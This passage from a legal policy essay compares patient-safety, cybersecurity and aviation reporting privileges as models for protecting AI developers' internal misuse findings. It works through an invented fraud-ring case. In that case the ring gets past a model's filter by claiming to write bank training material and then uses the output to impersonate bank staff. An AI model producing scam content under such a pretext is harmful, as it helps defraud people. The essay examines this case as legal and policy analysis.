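Congress created a similar division for medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act lets hospitals, doctors and other providers report errors to patient safety organizations, which are federally listed bodies that analyse errors and recommend improvements. Reports that a provider prepares for such an organization and sends to it become "patient safety work product", as do the organization's analyses and the provider's deliberations within its reporting system.

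This material is confidential and privileged in civil, criminal, administrative and disciplinary proceedings, in federal and state courts. Providers may not punish employees who report in good faith.

The patient's medical record, billing information and other original records remain open to discovery, as does any information that exists separately from the reporting system. A hospital therefore cannot hide a chart by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug, the patient can obtain the chart and question the nurse under oath. The patient cannot obtain the analysis in which the hospital concluded that two vials on the same shelf looked almost identical, but could hire an expert to examine the vials.

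The exceptions are much narrower than Appendix 3's. An injured patient cannot get the analysis simply because justice requires it. A criminal court can get it only if a judge examines it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

Courts have disagreed most about records that other laws require hospitals to keep. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege to information that state rules required in an incident report. The court softened that position two years later in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, letting a hospital keep such information in its protected system as long as it met its reporting duties to the state.

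Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover records that state law required the hospital to keep. But a federal appeals court ruled in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024) that a hospital could keep the privilege for material it also used for other purposes.

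A privilege for AI findings would face the same difficulty. As states require developers to document more incidents, a court following the Florida decision would find that less material qualified as voluntary. A legislature could avoid some of this litigation by specifying which facts a developer must record in an open file and which analysis it may keep in a protected one.

### Cyberattacks: protected sharing and protected reports

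The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses hackers used. Companies can share these signs, and ways of defending against the attack, with the government or each other. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Companies do not waive legal privilege by giving information to the federal government, and the information is exempt from disclosure under right-to-know laws. Regulators may not use it to take action against the company's lawful activities.

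The act does not stop customers from suing over the attack itself, and a company's own records remain open to discovery. It helps AI developers mainly when someone uses a model for hacking. A group that uses a chatbot to write messages for romance scams may never attack a computer system, so the act would not cover most findings about it.

The protection also depends on Congress renewing it. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. A later extension ran only to 30 September 2026, so a company relying on the act after that has to check whether Congress has renewed it again.

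The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Nobody may obtain these reports in discovery or use them as evidence in court, and the same applies to drafts and other records that a company created solely to prepare them.

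Federal, state and local authorities generally may not take enforcement action based on information they have only because of the report. If a company fails to report and the agency has to subpoena the information, the agency may pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators. This gives companies a reason to report on time.

The AI reporting laws have nothing like this, but the 2022 act wouldn't protect a typical misuse memo either, because an analyst writes it to repair a safeguard, not solely to prepare a report for the government. The act therefore protects what the company sends to the agency better than the candid internal discussion behind it.

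The act has also been slow to take effect. Four years after Congress passed it, companies still did not have to report, because the duty starts only when the agency's final rule applies. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026.

### Why Appendix 3 fits misuse badly

Appendix 3 protects honest mistakes better than it would protect findings about crime. Its exception (a) applies when facts reasonably indicate that criminal activity may have caused the event, even if the source of the report isn't the criminal. Fraud, hacking and threats are crimes, so exception (a) would cover most misuse findings, and an authority could release them without considering the effect on future reporting. A developer would gain very little from a rule that copied Appendix 3 word for word.

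The obvious fix is to limit the exception to wrongdoing by the source. The police could still use the finding against the customer, but to use it against the developer, a plaintiff would have to point to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime by the developer itself. A developer that knew about a fraud and kept taking the fraudster's money might still lose protection, as it should.

#### A company that profits

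A developer, the usual source of a misuse finding, is also harder to sympathize with than a pilot who misreads a display. The pilot gains nothing from the mistake, while the developer earns money from its customers, including dishonest ones, and decides how much to spend on catching them. The prospect of paying damages makes the developer consider harm to strangers when it sets that budget, and protecting its findings could weaken this incentive.

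Aviation has this problem too, because Annex 19 protects companies as well as individuals. One alternative is to protect only the analyst, by forbidding her employer to punish her for an honest finding. This would not disadvantage victims and is worth doing anyway, but the company would still have a reason to discourage frank memos, as Meta did.

#### What is missing behind the shield

Airlines need a licence to operate, and regulators can inspect them and ground their aircraft. The law requires reports of serious events, and independent investigators publish their findings after accidents. The public can more easily accept not seeing a pilot's report when officials have these other ways to find and correct dangers.

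American AI developers do not need a licence to train or release a model. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation and within limits OpenAI had agreed to. If a legislature separated reports from liability but ignored Chatzipanagiotis's recommendation on independent investigators, it would give developers aviation's protection without much of its oversight. The EU is better placed, since the AI Office can already fine developers of general-purpose models. Wei and Heim warn, however, that AI regulators would risk regulatory capture if they imitated the FAA's close cooperation with airlines.

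#### Victims without other evidence

Unlike a plane crash, an AI-assisted fraud may leave its victim with only the messages she received, which may not show which model wrote them. The developer's logs might be the only evidence connecting the model to her loss. The lack of other evidence would help her obtain the logs under Appendix 3's justice exception, but she might have no case if an absolute privilege covered them.

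Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. Any legal protection for misuse findings would have to make an exception to this rule or define carefully which documents it covers.

#### Protecting the analysis but not the logs

The best reply to these objections is to protect the analysis and leave the logs unprotected, much as the Patient Safety Act treats hospital records. Computers create the logs automatically, so disclosing them does not make anyone less candid. An analyst who fears a lawsuit can leave her opinion out of a memo, so protection is most likely to improve the record when it covers such memos.

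The logs may not last long enough, however. Ansari surveyed developers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for business and developer use for 30 days by default. Google kept prompts it had logged as suspicious for 90 days. Victims can take much longer than that to learn that a criminal used AI. A law that relied on open logs would have to make developers preserve them whenever they banned an account for serious misuse. Longer storage would also reduce privacy, since the logs may include conversations with innocent people.

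Logs are also better evidence of what the customer did than of what the company knew. They may show that a filter missed 40 suspicious requests, but not that a manager had received a warning about the filter and ignored it. With only the logs, plaintiffs could argue that the developer should have known, but would find it harder to win punitive damages.

A dishonest company could exploit this by recording warnings only in its protected analysis. To prevent that, Schwarcz and colleagues propose making the company disclose certain facts whatever else it keeps confidential. For AI misuse, these could include when the developer received each warning, when it identified the customer and what it changed afterwards. Its staff's opinions about who was to blame could stay protected.

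### An invented case: the fraud ring

This case is invented. In January 2027 a bank emails a large American AI developer to say that someone seems to be using the developer's model to impersonate the bank's security staff. Nobody replies. In March the developer's monitoring finds 60 accounts that belong to a fraud ring. In its prompts, the ring had claimed to be writing training material for bank employees. It then used the output to persuade customers to move their savings to "safe" accounts. The developer bans the ring and tells the police. By then, 400 people have lost a total of $9 million.

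One of them is a retired teacher who lost $80,000. In September she reads in a criminal indictment that the ring used this model, and she sues the developer for negligence. Three records matter to her case:

- The logs contain the ring's requests and the model's answers.
- An analyst's memo explains why the filter believed the story about training material. It says that a colleague overlooked the bank's email and that a sales manager had opposed identity checks for new business customers.
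- A revised risk assessment raises the developer's estimate of how many people a small ring can deceive at once, and recommends identity checks before the next model's release.

#### Under present US law

The logs are ordinary business records, so the teacher can request them in discovery. The judge can protect other people's privacy by having their names removed. But if the developer deletes logs after 30 days, most may be gone by mid-April. American law requires a company to preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and the two sides could dispute whether the developer should have expected one in March. The police may have a copy of whatever the developer sent them.

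She can probably get the memo too. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a law firm's advice to companies, explains that courts have increasingly ordered companies to hand over investigators' reports when the investigation seemed to serve a business purpose. The analyst's memo is full of technical findings and recommendations, so it looks like a business record.

Shumaker advises companies to run a separate investigation for their lawyers and to circulate its memoranda only to people who need them. A developer that followed this advice might keep its frankest account confidential, but it could lose the privilege by sharing that account widely. The people assessing the model's risks might then get a cautious business summary that left out the sales manager's objection. They could conclude that a better filter would be enough, when the developer also needs to check who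 its customers are.

The revised assessment is a business document and would be difficult to withhold. The rule that stops plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence might keep the new identity checks out of the trial, but it may not cover the analysis behind them. California's attorney general could also subpoena all three records.

#### Under a rule copied from Appendix 3

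If Congress adopted Appendix 3 for findings that AI developers volunteer to a federal safety body, and the developer submitted all three records, the memo and the assessment would start out protected. The logs might be too, since ICAO wants automatic recordings to have the same protection as reports.

The teacher then asks the judge to apply exception (a). Fraud clearly contributed to her loss, so the judge can release everything without weighing the effect on future reporting. The judge must add a safeguard, such as an order forbidding the teacher's lawyer to publish the documents. After an extra hearing, the teacher gets about the same evidence as she would under present law, while the public probably sees less of it. The next analyst has hardly any more reason than now to write frankly.

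#### If the exception covers only the developer's own wrongdoing

The outcome changes if Congress limits exception (a) to wrongdoing by the source and leaves the original logs unprotected. The teacher gets the logs, provided the developer has kept them. To get the memo, she must show facts that suggest gross negligence by the developer, or persuade the judge that justice requires its release.

She can get the January email from the bank, which can confirm that nobody replied. That gives her evidence of the warning without the memo, so the judge might reasonably leave the memo protected. She can also question the sales manager under oath. If he claims not to remember opposing identity checks, she may lose her best argument for punitive damages, though she could still prove that the developer was careless.

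The teacher has little need for the risk assessment, because the developer wrote it after she lost her money. Other developers might need it badly, since the ring could start using their models. The safety body could pass it to them without giving the teacher's lawyer a new document to use.

| Record | Present US law | Appendix 3 copied exactly | Exception limited to the developer's wrongdoing, with logs open |
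| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | Open to discovery if they still exist | Possibly protected, but exception (a) allows release | Open to discovery if they still exist |
| Analyst's memo | Probably open, unless lawyers controlled the investigation | Protected, but exception (a) allows release | Probably protected, because the bank has proof of its warning |
| Revised risk assessment | Probably open | Protected, but exception (a) allows release | Probably protected, because the teacher has little need for it |

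The narrower exception works fairly well in this case because the bank sent an email. If the bank had telephoned and kept no note, the analyst's memo might be the only proof that it had warned the developer. The judge would then have to weigh the teacher's claim against the candour of future memos, with no reliable way to estimate how much disclosure would reduce that candour. If the law also required the developer to disclose a dated list of the warnings it had received, the teacher could prove the call without seeing the memo, as long as the developer had honestly listed it.
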